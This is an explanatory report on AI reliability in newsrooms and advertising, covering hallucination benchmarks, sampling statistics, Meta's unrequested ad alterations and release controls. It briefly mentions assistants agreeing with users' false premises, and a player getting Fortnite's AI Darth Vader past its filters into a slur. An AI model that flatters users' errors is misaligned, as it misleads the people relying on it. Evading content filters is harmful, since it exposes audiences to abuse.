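Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it should have declined to answer. It is calculated only from the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, so it is not the share of all the model's answers that were false. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

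Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives enough data to calculate the share of wrong answers for three models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 11%, so about 5% of its answers were wrong. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 follow from its hallucination rate of 50% and its score of 48 on an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

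| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% |

Out of 100 questions, Opus gets about seven more right than Carbon and about a dozen more wrong. A researcher who verifies every answer might prefer Opus, because a wrong lead does little harm and a blank is no help. For text that nobody will check, Carbon looks much safer, and Argon could be safer still if the publisher can accept so many unanswered questions.

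Newsroom software usually has a source document, so these figures overstate how often it will invent something. They matter most when the document lacks a needed detail. If a police statement gives only a suspect's surname and the template requires a full name, a model that tends to guess may supply a first name, and the resulting full name may belong to a real person.

### Getting it right every time

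In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model is right every time, whereas most tests report how often it is right on a single try. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four closely related versions, and gave them to 18 models. In one question, the model has to look at a picture and count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them, and in another it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

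The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all versions of a question, they succeeded on only 85.8% of the question groups on average, and the best model succeeded on 92.4%.

These figures can't be used as error rates for ordinary work. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the test is harder than its questions look. The gap between the two kinds of score is more useful to a publisher. A model that describes one photograph correctly may get a very similar one wrong, or get the same one wrong the next time. If software describes each picture correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will describe all 20 pictures in a gallery correctly only 54% of the time.

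Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models longer to reason helped much less with perception than with text. An archive that uses AI to describe its footage therefore shouldn't assume that the descriptions are as reliable as a summary by the same model, or that a slower setting will fix the errors.

### Unusual inputs and new models

An average error rate depends on the mix of items in the test. In the EBU study, the journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 47% of answers about how many people the Myanmar earthquake had killed. The assistants struggled with fast-changing stories, complicated timelines and detailed figures, all of which are common in news. A newsroom that tests software on last year's stories will probably underestimate its error rate on current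 news, because the facts of the older stories have settled.

A system's overall error rate can also change after testing if the mix of material changes. Suppose software that writes match reports gets 1% of ordinary reports wrong but 30% of reports on abandoned matches, because it treats the score at the interruption as the final result. If one match in 100 is abandoned, the overall error rate is about 1.3%. On a stormy weekend with a fifth of matches abandoned, the same software has an error rate of nearly 7%.

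A user's mistake can be another unusual input. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) cites earlier findings that assistants may agree with a user's errors instead of correcting them. A producer who asks for a paragraph on a minister's resignation may get one even if the minister hasn't resigned. Few test sets would reveal this unless someone had deliberately included questions with false premises.

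A new version of a model can make an old measurement useless, even if the new version is better overall. GPT-6 Astra guessed on 50% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra on 59%. The rate for Google's models rose from 4% to 11% between Argon and Carbon. Artificial Analysis also found that GPT-6.2 Sol was more likely than its predecessor to leave out key facts when answering questions about software code, and scored 14 points lower on that test. A newsroom editor could miss omissions in a summary, because nothing looks wrong with the sentences that are there.

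Over a longer period, the tests change too. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The following spring, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* put OpenAI's leading model at 86%. Guessing may well have fallen by a third or more since then, but the old and new rates aren't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and rewritten faulty ones.

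Whenever a supplier updates its model, a publisher can check for new errors by rerunning a saved set of past inputs, including difficult ones. The set needs new inputs from time to time, because once a team has adjusted its instructions until the software handles every item, a perfect score shows little about how the software will handle anything else.

### The rule of three

A publisher therefore needs to test its own software on its own material. Lijo's rule of thumb for audits that find no errors comes from a short calculation.

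If the error rate is p, the chance that n independent items are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a sample with no errors is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

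If an editor checks 300 randomly chosen items and finds no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than 1%. If the publisher then releases 10,000 items, up to about 100 could be faulty at that limit. Checking 3,000 items and finding no errors lowers the limit to 0.1%, or about 10 faulty items in 10,000. At £3 a check, the smaller sample costs £900 and the larger one £9,000, so lowering the limit tenfold costs ten times as much.

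If the editor does find errors, the limit rises quickly, to about 1.6% with one error in 300 and about 2.1% with two. It is a mistake to fix the one faulty item and then treat the sample as clean.

The rule depends on several assumptions that newsrooms can easily break:

- The sample has to come at random from the items that the publisher will release. Three hundred captions from one evening's bulletin, with one presenter in a quiet studio, say very little about a phone-in from a football ground.
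- The errors have to be independent. When faults affect whole batches, 300 items from one good batch are closer to a single observation.
- The software has to stay the same, which it may not do for long.
- The editor has to notice every error. An editor who notices 70% of them has a limit of 3/(0.7 × 300), or 1.4%, and the true limit could be higher because nobody knows the 70% exactly.
- The team has to accept the first result. If it keeps adjusting the software and drawing new samples until one is clean, it will eventually get a clean sample by luck.

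A large random sample can contain few of the items that matter most. Suppose one match report in 100 mentions a disciplinary case. A random sample of 3,000 reports will contain about 30 of them, and even if all 30 are correct, the upper limit on the error rate for that kind of report is still about 10%. The publisher would do better to sample those reports separately, or to check them all and use the clean sample to justify releasing the rest unchecked.

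### Tasks judged by taste

Choosing images for a mood board is a matter of taste, with no correct answer to check against as there is for a caption. If the director of the flood documentary asks for images of a drowned village, some may be too cheerful or look like holiday advertisements. The director generates twenty, keeps three and discards the rest. Because the director has seen every image that anyone else will use, choosing them is itself a check before release.

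When a director picks one image from a batch, the measure of reliability that matters is the chance that the batch contains at least one good image. If the director would like one image in five, that chance is 89% for a batch of ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰) and almost 99% for a batch of twenty. An 80% failure rate would make a captioning system useless, but here the director only spends a few seconds looking at bad pictures.

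In the results from Kelly and colleagues, one of the weakest models was right every time in only 18.6% of the groups of questions, but right at least once in nearly 99%. Those questions had correct answers and pictures don't, so the figures don't apply to pictures. Still, a cheap model that is too erratic to publish anything by itself may be good at producing options for someone to choose from.

Tests of creative output also tend to measure preference. Artificial Analysis, for example, has human graders rate interactive 3D scenes, and in November 2026 its ratings put GPT-6.2 Astra at 1318 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1271. For office documents, it rated the presentation of Gemini 4 Carbon's work 293 Elo points above Argon's, which means Carbon's document should win about 84% of direct comparisons. These ratings help a studio choose a tool, but they don't measure how many of the preferred scenes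 have defects, such as a door that opens into a wall, or how many of the well-presented documents contain a false figure.

Choosing among several outputs, like checking one, can miss errors that the person isn't looking for. A producer picking a music bed, the quiet track under a voice-over, listens for mood and pace and may never notice that the tune closely resembles a well-known song. Hearing nine alternatives won't help. In a rough cut, the first loose assembly of a film, the software might trim an engineer's answer from "the dam was safe, as far as we knew" to "the dam was safe". An editor comparing several cuts could well prefer the shorter version because it is punchier. Even after the editor has checked the cut for rhythm, somebody still has to compare the quotation with the recording before the film goes out.

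When no person chooses which version to use, nobody checks the output before it is released. An advertiser, for example, can have software generate a thousand versions of an advertisement, show each to a small audience and keep whichever gets the most clicks, so the public are the first people to see the bad versions.

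## What a mistake costs and who pays for it

When an advertiser lets the public find the bad versions of an ad, the public bears part of the loss. A company that estimates the loss L from its own accounts will miss that part, which is sometimes most of the total.

### Types of loss

Correction is the easiest cost to see. In *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools* (Gray, 2026), Ori Gold, who runs the Australian agency Bench Media, describes what staff do when software spoils an advertisement. They pause it, disable the feature that changed it, restore the approved version, and check what viewers see once it is running again. This takes staff time, and the money spent on showing the faulty version is also lost.

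Audiences also lose money or time, and rarely get it back. Brie Read, chief executive of the British hosiery brand Snag, gave the example of a shopper who buys a rainbow handbag because of an AI-generated picture of a bag that never existed (Marketing Brew's *Meta’s AI push has made its way into ad creative*). If 10,000 people each waste a pound's worth of time on a false notice, the total loss is £10,000, but perhaps nobody will complain, so counting complaints is a poor way to estimate this kind of loss.

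Legal claims are rarer but can be far larger. A false statement that damages someone's reputation may be defamatory, and a picture that misrepresents a product may break consumer law. Companies can't count on blaming the software. Stacked Marketer's *AI giveth, and AI taketh away* reports that a German court ruled that Google can be liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. The court reached this ruling because it treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

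An error can also infringe someone's rights without misleading anybody. A model who agrees to a photo shoot has not agreed to let software redraw her face, and a photographer may object to a changed picture even if every viewer can see that it is fake.

Mistakes can also damage a newspaper's reputation. Correction costs arrive the same day and legal claims perhaps a year later, but no expense is recorded when a reader quietly stops trusting the paper. A publisher that calculates L from last quarter's corrections will almost certainly underestimate it.

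### What makes an error severe

It helps to split the loss in two:

L = F + Nh

Here F is the loss that occurs however few people see the error, N is the exposure, meaning the number of people the error reaches before the release stops, and h is the average loss per person reached. Suppose an advertisement for £40 shoes shows a 20% discount that has ended, and the shop decides to honour it. Each order costs the shop £8, so 10 orders cost £80 and 1,000 cost £8,000. Nearly all of this loss depends on N, so stopping the advertisement quickly would avoid most of it. A false accusation against a named person has a large F, because that person can lose their job even if only their employer reads it.

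Errors about real people and real products are worse because somebody can act on them. An extra arm on a generated cyclist in a mood board harms no one, but the picture in an advertisement for a particular bicycle shows customers what they will receive, so an error in it could mislead them.

Mistakes in safety information can do a lot of harm to each viewer. If a caption turns "the water is not safe to drink" into "the water is now safe to drink", it may do more harm to a few hundred viewers than a misspelled name does to a million. The harm also depends on context. Gold mentioned automatic crops that hide a disclaimer, which may matter little in a yoghurt advertisement but a great deal in one for a loan.

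A mistake does more harm when it appears under a trusted name, because more people may believe it and the organization's reputation may suffer. The BBC's logo made Apple's false alert about Luigi Mangione easier to believe, and the alert put the BBC's reputation at risk.

### Audience comfort with automated news

Some readers dislike automated news even when it is correct. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 Digital News Report, an annual survey of news audiences, 18% of people across all the countries surveyed were comfortable with news produced mostly by AI with some human oversight. In Australia, 21% were comfortable with it, up from 17% a year earlier, and 45% were comfortable with news produced mostly by journalists with some help from AI (University of Technology Sydney, 2025).

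In a separate six-country survey for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, 12% of respondents were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, and 21% were comfortable when a person controlled the process, according to Reporterzy.info. 62% were comfortable with news made entirely by people.

Human control closes 9 points of a 50-point gap. If discomfort makes a publisher lose readers, most of that loss comes from using AI at all, and adding an editor won't prevent it. The loss therefore matters when deciding whether to automate a story, and much less when deciding whether to check it.

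The surveys don't show how many readers a publisher would lose, since people can keep reading something that makes them uncomfortable. But companies may be too optimistic about their audiences. *Meta is auto-generating AI ads for its advertisers* (Parisi, 2026) cites an advertising industry report in which 82% of advertising executives believed Gen Z felt positive about AI advertisements, while only 45% of Gen Z did.

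### Meta's automatic changes to advertisements

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, offers advertisers a set of automated tools called Advantage+. Some control who sees an advertisement or how a budget is divided. Others change the advertisement itself by cropping it, rewriting the text, or generating new images from the advertiser's own.

Snag says it never uses generative AI in its advertising and pays artists and photographers to make all of it. Its customers began to complain about advertisements that looked artificial. Some showed thinner models than the ones Snag had photographed, some replaced Black models with white women, and one showed a woman with three legs. Read told Parisi that Meta was altering 5% of the company's advertisements although Snag had opted out of every AI feature it could. Marketing Brew reports that Snag first noticed changes in summer 2025 but did not warn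 customers publicly until February 2026, so shoppers may have been seeing the altered models for half a year before the warning.

The accounts of Meta's response are hard to reconcile. According to Parisi, Meta contacted Snag after the public warning and said it had turned the feature off for all advertisers. Marketing Brew reports only that Meta turned off AI testing for Snag's account at the brand's request. A Meta spokesperson also told Marketing Brew that advertisers could opt out of the tests at any time and that the tests used a small share of ad impressions.

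In June 2026 the American outdoor retailer REI ran an Instagram advertisement for a bicycle from the French brand Van Rysel. The bicycle had a second pair of handlebars attached to the saddle, a missing crank arm, and brakes on the wrong side of the wheel. The advertisement stayed up for about a week, until people on Reddit and Instagram had mocked it and the magazine Fast Company had written about it. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital advertising, REI said that Meta had automatically enrolled it in a personalisation tool that had altered a genuine photograph.

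That picture harmed REI, Van Rysel and the model, Amity Rockwell, though none of them had chosen to use the AI tool. REI had to apologise, and a Reddit post attacking it for using AI "slop" while claiming to care about the environment gathered nearly 960 votes. Van Rysel's product looked absurd in the advertisement. Rockwell had posed for a real shoot and found that the software had altered her face as well as the bicycle.

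AI features that advertisers turn off can come back on. The agency Formada Social found that this happened even when it copied advertisements it had already approved. All eight advertisers and agency executives whom Business Insider interviewed in 2026 said that cleaning up after Meta's AI had become routine, according to The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools*. Several agencies described a bug that switched settings back on. EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI ad tools are creating new risks for marketers* reports that one executive said the bug had affected most of their 15 clients.

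A Meta spokesperson said that since March 2026 the company had saved advertisers' opt-outs and applied them to later campaigns (Marketing Brew, *How Meta’s AI push is changing ad creation*, 2026). Agencies were still describing the bug in July, so the change either didn't fix it or covered only some of the features.

An advertiser can also approve an advertisement and later find that Meta has added a new feature to it. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported complaints about an AI feature that Meta had activated in advertisements that were already running. Susan Harangi of the agency Edge Marketing told Gray that Meta had done the same to advertisements her agency launched before the features existed. In October 2026 Meta notified advertisers that it would add product browsing to their existing advertisements. People who tapped one might see product details and suggestions inside Facebook or Instagram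 before reaching the shop's website. Advertisers had about two weeks to opt out, according to *Meta will turn on product browsing in existing ads on October 28* (Rijo, 2026).

The following month, marketing adviser Bram Van der Hallen discovered a subtler problem. Meta could take a discount from a shop's website and show it in a copied advertisement, even if the shop had turned promotions off in the original. To prevent this, the shop had to change a separate setting in Commerce Manager, the tool for managing its catalogue, according to *Meta’s AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026), which draws on PPC Land's report. Even a correctly copied discount can be an expensive mistake, for instance if the offer is only for new customers.

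Nobody outside Meta knows how often these changes go wrong. Read's 5% is the share of advertisements that Meta altered, and many of those alterations may have been harmless. Business Insider's eight interviewees don't give a rate either. Ashley Banks of Iced Media, an agency that works for several large beauty brands, told Parisi that she had seen no other AI-generated advertisements go out without the advertiser's consent. Gold's estimate is probably the most useful, though vague. Unacceptable changes didn't happen in every campaign, but they happened often enough that Bench Media now routinely checks for them.

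When Business Insider asked about the errors, Meta pointed to its terms, which acknowledge that AI can make mistakes and hold advertisers responsible for reviewing the output. That rule is reasonable when an advertiser generates a picture, looks at it and decides to use it. It makes much less sense when the software changes a picture after the advertiser has approved it. According to PPC Land, Meta could make such changes without notifying the advertiser or asking for approval.

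*Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026), citing Adweek's reporting, describes Meta terms that took effect on 30 October 2026. They make advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever Meta's AI features create or change, including features that Meta itself turns on. The earlier terms assumed a choice, making advertisers responsible for AI tools that they "may choose to use". Advertisers who object to the new terms can stop using Meta's products for business, and those who keep advertising have accepted them. The terms settle whether Meta or the advertiser pays for a mistake, but people who model in the ads and shoppers who see them never agreed to those terms.

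### Who saves and who loses

The trouble with this arrangement is that the company deciding whether to check doesn't bear most of the loss. Suppose a platform's software alters a shop's advertisements, and each altered one earns the platform an extra £2 and the shop an extra £3. One in 1,000 contains an error that costs £10,000 in total, so the expected loss is £10 per altered advertisement. The platform bears 1% of that, and the shop and its customers bear the rest. The platform could check each one for £1 and would catch 80% of the errors. Leaving out the small cost of repairs, the average result per altered advertisement is:

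| | Unchecked | Checked by the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | +£1.90 | +£0.98 |
| Shop and its customers | −£6.90 | +£1.02 |
| Everyone together | −£5.00 | +£2.00 |

The check would turn a loss of £5 into a gain of £2. But it costs the platform £1 and saves it only 8p, so a platform that looks only at its own money leaves the advertisements unchecked. Economists call a cost that one party imposes on others an externality. This can happen even when the platform is careful and right about its error rate.

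The shop could do the checking, but that would cost much more. If the platform alters 5% of the shop's advertisements without marking which, the shop has to look at 20 on average to find one altered version. At £1 per check, it would spend £20 to avoid about £8 of expected loss. Viewers may not be able to tell which advertisements were altered either, because Meta says that not all advertisements made with its generative features carry its "AI info" label.

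The shop does better to opt out, giving up the £3 gain to avoid the £9.90 loss. Agencies have done roughly this. Edge Marketing, for example, disables most of the features as standard practice. A working opt-out lets the party that bears the loss decide, so it would solve most of the problem for any shop that knows about it. Reports of settings turning back on therefore matter more than the strangest pictures. The default also matters, because a small shop that has never opened the settings page stays enrolled.

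The example assumes that errors cost more than the alterations earn, which Meta would dispute. A spokesperson told Marketing Brew that, according to the company's data, most advertisers got stronger results with automation. For product browsing, Meta reported an average of 3% more conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants) in a test across about 117,700 advertisers. A gain of that size across so many businesses would be worth a lot of money, and Rijo reports that Meta stated more than 99% confidence in it.

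But a few businesses can lose heavily even when the average business gains. A business that makes £10,000 a month from its advertisements might earn roughly £300 more with 3% more conversions. If it also has a 1% chance each month of an embarrassment that costs it £50,000, its expected monthly loss is £500, and it would be better off without the feature. The test also lasted only 15 days and, judging by the notice, counted conversions. It would miss a customer who sees a distorted product and decides months later to shop elsewhere.

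The agency Edge Marketing put an AI-generated background behind one version of an advertisement and left the product and text untouched. Over a month, that version led to five purchases and the original to none, but the AI version also received twice the spending. If the two worked equally well and purchases were proportional to spending, all five would still go to the AI version about 13% of the time (2/3 to the fifth power). Harangi said the agency wouldn't draw a broad conclusion from the test. It does suggest a safer way to use the tools, with the software changing the background while a person keeps control of the product.

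No public document shows Meta making this calculation about AI changes, but the company has made a similar one about fraud. Horwitz and Tham, reporting for Reuters, found internal documents in which Meta compared the cost of stricter enforcement against scam advertisements with the penalties governments might impose. The same documents show that Meta aimed to reduce its income from such advertisements, so it may not have been indifferent to the harm. Still, they suggest that how much Meta checks depends partly on what it expects to pay itself.

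### Meta's interest in keeping advertisers

Meta has a reason to avoid upsetting advertisers, who provide nearly all its revenue. In the example above, the platform would start checking if it bore more than an eighth of the loss, or £1,250 for each £10,000 error. Its share could reach that amount through refunds, legal claims or lost business.

This pressure shows signs of working. Snag got a response after its customers complained in public, and Read thought their reaction had made a difference. The saved opt-outs arrived the next month. Snag was also considering moving some of its spending to Reddit, TikTok, Substack and podcasts, and at least one agency, Exverus, pulled live advertisements to remove changes Meta had made, according to Rijo.

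Most advertisers seem to stay, though. Jessica Gleim, a consultant, saw Meta's software suggest turning a client's pyjama dress into a shirt and trousers, and still called Meta "the best platform" because of its data (AdExchanger's *Meta’s Slop Problem; What’s A Media Buyer To Do?*). Meta earned about $196 billion from advertising in 2025, so no single brand can hurt it much by leaving.

Meta auctions its advertising space, which weakens the threat further because the next bidder takes the space when an advertiser leaves. Suppose a shop that spends £100,000 a year moves a tenth of it elsewhere after a bad error. If the next bidders pay 5% less, the platform loses £500 rather than £10,000. A £500 loss is well below the £1,250 that would make checking worthwhile. Advertisers would have more influence if many left together, because the remaining bids would then fall.

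Advertisers who want to leave Meta also need a better platform to move to. The games publisher Finji said that TikTok had generated advertisements without the publisher's approval that showed a Black character in a racist and sexualised way. Google's automated tool, Performance Max, also crops and rewrites advertisements, but brands told Business Insider that it had largely avoided Meta's worst failures. If that is right, Meta's errors are not an unavoidable part of automating advertisements on a large platform.

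Public pressure also works best against errors that look ridiculous. People are much more likely to share a picture of a bicycle with two handlebars than an advertisement with a hidden disclaimer or a slightly wrong offer, although either of those could cost customers more. David Halter of the advertising group Dentsu made a similar point to Gray, saying that an extra limb might be funny in an industry article but that a wrong price or product claim was a different matter.

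Lawsuits could eventually move more of the loss back to the platform. The *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), filed against Meta over scam advertisements, alleges that the company uses its own tools, including AI, to create and modify such advertisements. The allegation is unproven, and the case concerns fraud rather than a spoiled photograph. But if courts came to treat the platform as a maker of the content its software changes, its 1% share in the example could rise substantially.

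### The Chicago Sun-Times reading list

Unlike Snag and REI, the *Chicago Sun-Times* had a chance to check the AI's output. In May 2025 it published a summer reading list of 15 books, 10 of which did not exist. The list attributed the invented titles to real authors, including Isabel Allende. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had compiled it with AI for King Features, a company that supplies ready-made material to newspapers. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* also ran the list. Buscaglia admitted to the news site 404 Media that he had not checked what the AI produced. The *Sun-Times* said its newsroom had neither created nor approved the section containing the list.

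Checking a few titles would have taken minutes. Ten of the 15 were invented, so anyone who looked up three at random had a 98% chance of finding at least one fake. Buscaglia could have done that, and so could an editor at King Features or at either newspaper. The newspapers had bought a finished section partly to avoid the work of producing one, and each party could easily have assumed that an earlier one had read it properly.

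The newspaper's reputation suffered because its name was on the section. Few readers would have known who King Features was, and having bought the section from someone else is a poor defence for a publication that people pay to select and verify what they read. The authors had to put up with being credited with books they had never written, and readers wasted time looking for those books.

Unlike in Meta's case, the person who saved time by using AI also suffered heavily from the mistake. King Features stopped working with Buscaglia, whose name was attached to the mistake in news reports around the world. Buscaglia had strong reasons to look up the titles but didn't. Making the party that automates bear the loss would correct the platform's calculation in the example above, but it wouldn't change the behavior of someone who never makes the calculation. To catch the mistake, an editor at the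 Sun-Times would have had to read the section before it went to the printer.

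## Stopping, delaying and undoing an automated release

Once the *Sun-Times* had delivered its reading list, nobody could take it back. Publishers can often limit a mistake by holding an item for a few minutes, showing it to a few people first, switching the software off or taking the item down. A hold can prevent the whole loss. Action after release can only reduce exposure, the N in L = F + Nh, not the fixed loss F.

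### How exposure grows

For an item that people find over time, such as a web page, exposure is roughly

exposure = audience per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to stop)

Suppose a false story gets 200 new readers a minute. Someone at the paper notices the error after 25 minutes and takes another five minutes to find an editor who can remove the story. By then, 200 × 30 = 6,000 people have read it. An instant off switch would have spared 1,000 of them, while noticing the error after five minutes instead of 25 would have spared 4,000.

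Many publishers rely on readers to report errors in automated stories. If one reader in 2,000 reports an error, about 2,000 people will see it before the first report arrives, however popular the story is. That takes ten minutes at 200 readers a minute and nearly 17 hours at two a minute. Stopping quickly after the report matters much more for the popular story, because a ten-minute delay exposes another 2,000 readers to the error, compared with 20 for the less popular one.

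The audience per minute must count only new people. If 20,000 people are watching a livestream when a character says something abusive, they all hear it at once. If the remark loops and another 500 people join each minute, 25,000 will have heard it after ten minutes. Cutting the stream after one minute would only reduce that to 20,500.

### Holding an item before release

A held item waits for an editor's approval, for a fixed time, or for the result of an automatic check. Only the first is a check before release in the sense used so far, because the other two can run without anyone reading the item.

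On 21 June 2017, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that a magnitude 6.8 earthquake had struck near Santa Barbara. The story came from Quakebot, a program that fills a template with figures from the US Geological Survey's (USGS) email alerts. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology had been correcting the location of a real earthquake from 1925. The USGS website showed the correction properly, but its email system changed the year to 2025 and sent an alert, according to iMediaEthics, a site that covers journalistic standards.

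The newspaper told iMediaEthics that an editor reviews each Quakebot story before publication, but that the accompanying tweet was automated. If an editor did approve the story, they probably had little to compare it with, because Quakebot uses a single source. The email alert gave a date eight years in the future, so an automatic rule that held any story about an earthquake with a future date would have stopped it. So would a rule that compared the alert with the USGS website.

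CBS News reported that false alarms from the alert service were fairly common but rarely involved such large earthquakes or such populated areas, and that the USGS usually retracted them quickly. Quakebot could therefore have published reports of small earthquakes at once and held reports of large ones for a few minutes to see whether the USGS retracted the alert. The software would have had to check for a deleted alert rather than a correction, because the USGS deleted its false message quickly but took about an hour to post a correction.

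Holding a story does the most harm when readers want the news quickly. Holding the earthquake report would have done little harm because, as the *Times* later pointed out, people in Los Angeles would have felt a real earthquake of that size before the email arrived. But a sports site that held every goal alert for five minutes would lose readers to its rivals.

### The broadcast delay

Radio and television stations can delay a live broadcast by a few seconds. Equipment stores the signal, and a producer who hears something unacceptable presses a button that deletes the stored part, and the programme jumps ahead to the present moment. With a seven-second delay, the producer has to hear the problem, understand it and press the button in the time it takes to say about 17 words at 150 words a minute.

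Deleting all the stored material removes the broadcast delay. The equipment can rebuild the delay by playing the programme more slowly than it happens, but at 2% slower, recovering seven seconds takes almost six minutes. A second outburst in that time may go straight to air.

A seven-second broadcast delay works well against swearing, because any producer recognises a swear word immediately. It is much less effective against false statements. If an AI presenter announces that a minister has resigned, the producer can't check the claim in that time.

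Software usually writes a line of AI-generated speech before a synthetic voice reads it, so a filter can examine the whole line before the audience hears it. *Nothing, Forever*, an endless animated parody of *Seinfeld* that began on the streaming site Twitch in December 2022, could have used a very long delay, since viewers couldn't tell whether the script was ten seconds or an hour old. But to have a person watching at all times, the small art collective behind it would have had to cover 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs.

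In a conversation, even a short delay is a problem. In May 2025 Epic Games added a Darth Vader character to its game *Fortnite* that answered players aloud, using Google's Gemini model and a synthetic copy of the actor James Earl Jones's voice. Seven seconds of silence before each reply would have spoiled the effect, and Epic would have needed a producer to monitor every conversation. Only automatic filters could act in time, and players tried to get past them. PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025) describes a player who got the character to say a homophobic slur by asking about British slang for cigarettes. Players also seem to have used joke names that look harmless in writing but sound obscene when spoken, which a filter that checks only the text can easily miss.

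### Releasing to a small audience first

Software companies often use staged releases, in which they give a new feature to a small share of users, look at the complaints, and widen the release if nothing seems wrong. Their engineers or managers decide when to move to the next stage.

A test release to a small audience may draw no complaints even when something is wrong. If one viewer in 2,000 notices and reports an error, then by the rule of three the test needs an audience of about 6,000 to have a 95% chance of at least one report. With an audience of 500, the chance is only 22%.

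Amazon introduced AI-made video recaps of its series in this way in November 2025. It began with a US test of five series on television devices and expected all eligible users to have the recaps by 24 November, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is trialing using AI to generate recaps* (2025). One of the series was *Fallout*, which is set before and after a nuclear war. The recap placed scenes from 2077 in the 1950s. It also said that a character offered the heroine a choice between leaving with him and dying, when her real choice was to follow him or stay behind, as TheWrap's *Amazon Puts Error-Riddled AI ‘Fallout’ Recap Back in the Vault* explains. The pre-war world looks like the 1950s, so a reviewer who had never watched the series might have missed the wrong date. Fans noticed it, and Amazon took the recap down on 12 December, five days before the second season began.

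TechRadar reported that Amazon had generated the recaps in advance, so viewers of *Fallout* presumably all got the same video. Someone who knew the series could have found both errors in minutes by watching the video once, whereas the staged release took about three weeks to reveal them.

Apple released its summaries of news alerts in stages, but a warning at one stage didn't stop the next. On 21 November 2024, a summary of *New York Times* alerts apparently read "Netanyahu arrested", when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. The BBC credited a screenshot of the summary to Ken Schwencke, the journalist who had created Quakebot, but could not verify it independently. About three weeks later, Apple launched the feature in the UK, and the false alert about Luigi Mangione appeared the same week.

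Starting a release with one series limits how many programmes can go wrong, but not how many people see the result. In September 2026 Prime Video introduced AI lip-syncing, which matches actors' mouths to a dubbed track, on a single series, *Maxton Hall*, with more titles planned. But Amazon calls *Maxton Hall* its most-watched international original ever, and it released the dubs worldwide.

### Limits on volume

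A publisher can also set the software to pause after releasing a certain number of items until a person has checked some of them. Because the limit depends only on a count, it works overnight and doesn't require anyone to notice a mistake.

A limit on how much software can release before a person checks it is most useful against repeated faults. Suppose a results feed swaps the home and away teams in 10,000 match reports, at a loss of £20 each. If the software pauses after 100 reports and an editor spots the swap, the loss is £2,000 instead of £200,000. An advertiser can similarly limit first-day spending on each new version of an advertisement.

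A limit of one alert an hour would not have stopped the Mangione alert, because a single alert did the harm. Limits also get in the way on busy days, because an election or a real disaster produces a burst of items much as a fault does. Staff who have to override the limit every time there is big news may stop checking why it was triggered.

### Off switches

People who can stop an automated release may keep it running despite a known problem because they don't want to lose the service. One Sunday in February 2023, the version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that wrote the Twitch show *Nothing, Forever* began to fail, and the show cycled through empty rooms. Its creators switched to an older, less sophisticated version to avoid downtime, according to their statement in a *Guardian* report collected by the AI Incident Database. The older model then produced a stand-up routine with transphobic remarks, and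 Twitch suspended the channel for 14 days.

The empty rooms were dull but harmless. A backup model needs the same tests as the main one, but probably gets fewer because nobody expects to use it. Shacknews' *AI Seinfeld banned on Twitch over transphobic jokes* reported that the creators planned to add OpenAI's moderation system before going back on air, and were looking for a second moderation service in case that one failed.

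An automated feature is easier to switch off when there is a good substitute. When Apple stopped summarising news, its phones could show the publishers' original alerts. Prime Video viewers could read a recap elsewhere. *Nothing, Forever* could not continue without a working model, so its creators had a strong reason to keep some model running.

The party harmed by an error may be unable to turn off the system that made it. When Apple's summaries appeared under the BBC's name, the BBC could complain, but only Apple or the phone's owner could turn them off. Advertisers on Meta can opt out of automated features, but some say those features turned back on by themselves.

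Apple was slow to act on the BBC's complaint of December 2024. On 3 January, new summaries of BBC alerts falsely named the winner of the world darts championship before the match had finished and invented an announcement by the tennis player Rafael Nadal about his sexuality, according to Silicon Republic's *Apple to update AI feature after BBC issues complaint* (2025). Apple first promised clearer labels. It then disabled news summaries in a test version of iOS 18.3, which it released to everyone on 27 January, according to Android Authority's *Latest iOS 18.3 update 'fixes' AI notifications* (2025).

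So the stop was itself released in stages. Because the summarising model runs on the phone, any phone without the update presumably went on summarising the news. A company can avoid this by having each device check with a server every hour or so whether the feature is still allowed to run. The company has to build in this check before releasing the feature.

Epic kept Darth Vader in *Fortnite* and changed the software to block the replies that players had already exposed. The character went live at 7 a.m. Eastern time on 16 May. A clip of him swearing was circulating by 8:30, and a clip of him using a slur appeared about 40 minutes later. Epic announced a fix at 11:19, and told a reporter that it had made the fix "within 30 minutes of this happening in-game", according to GamesRadar's *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*.

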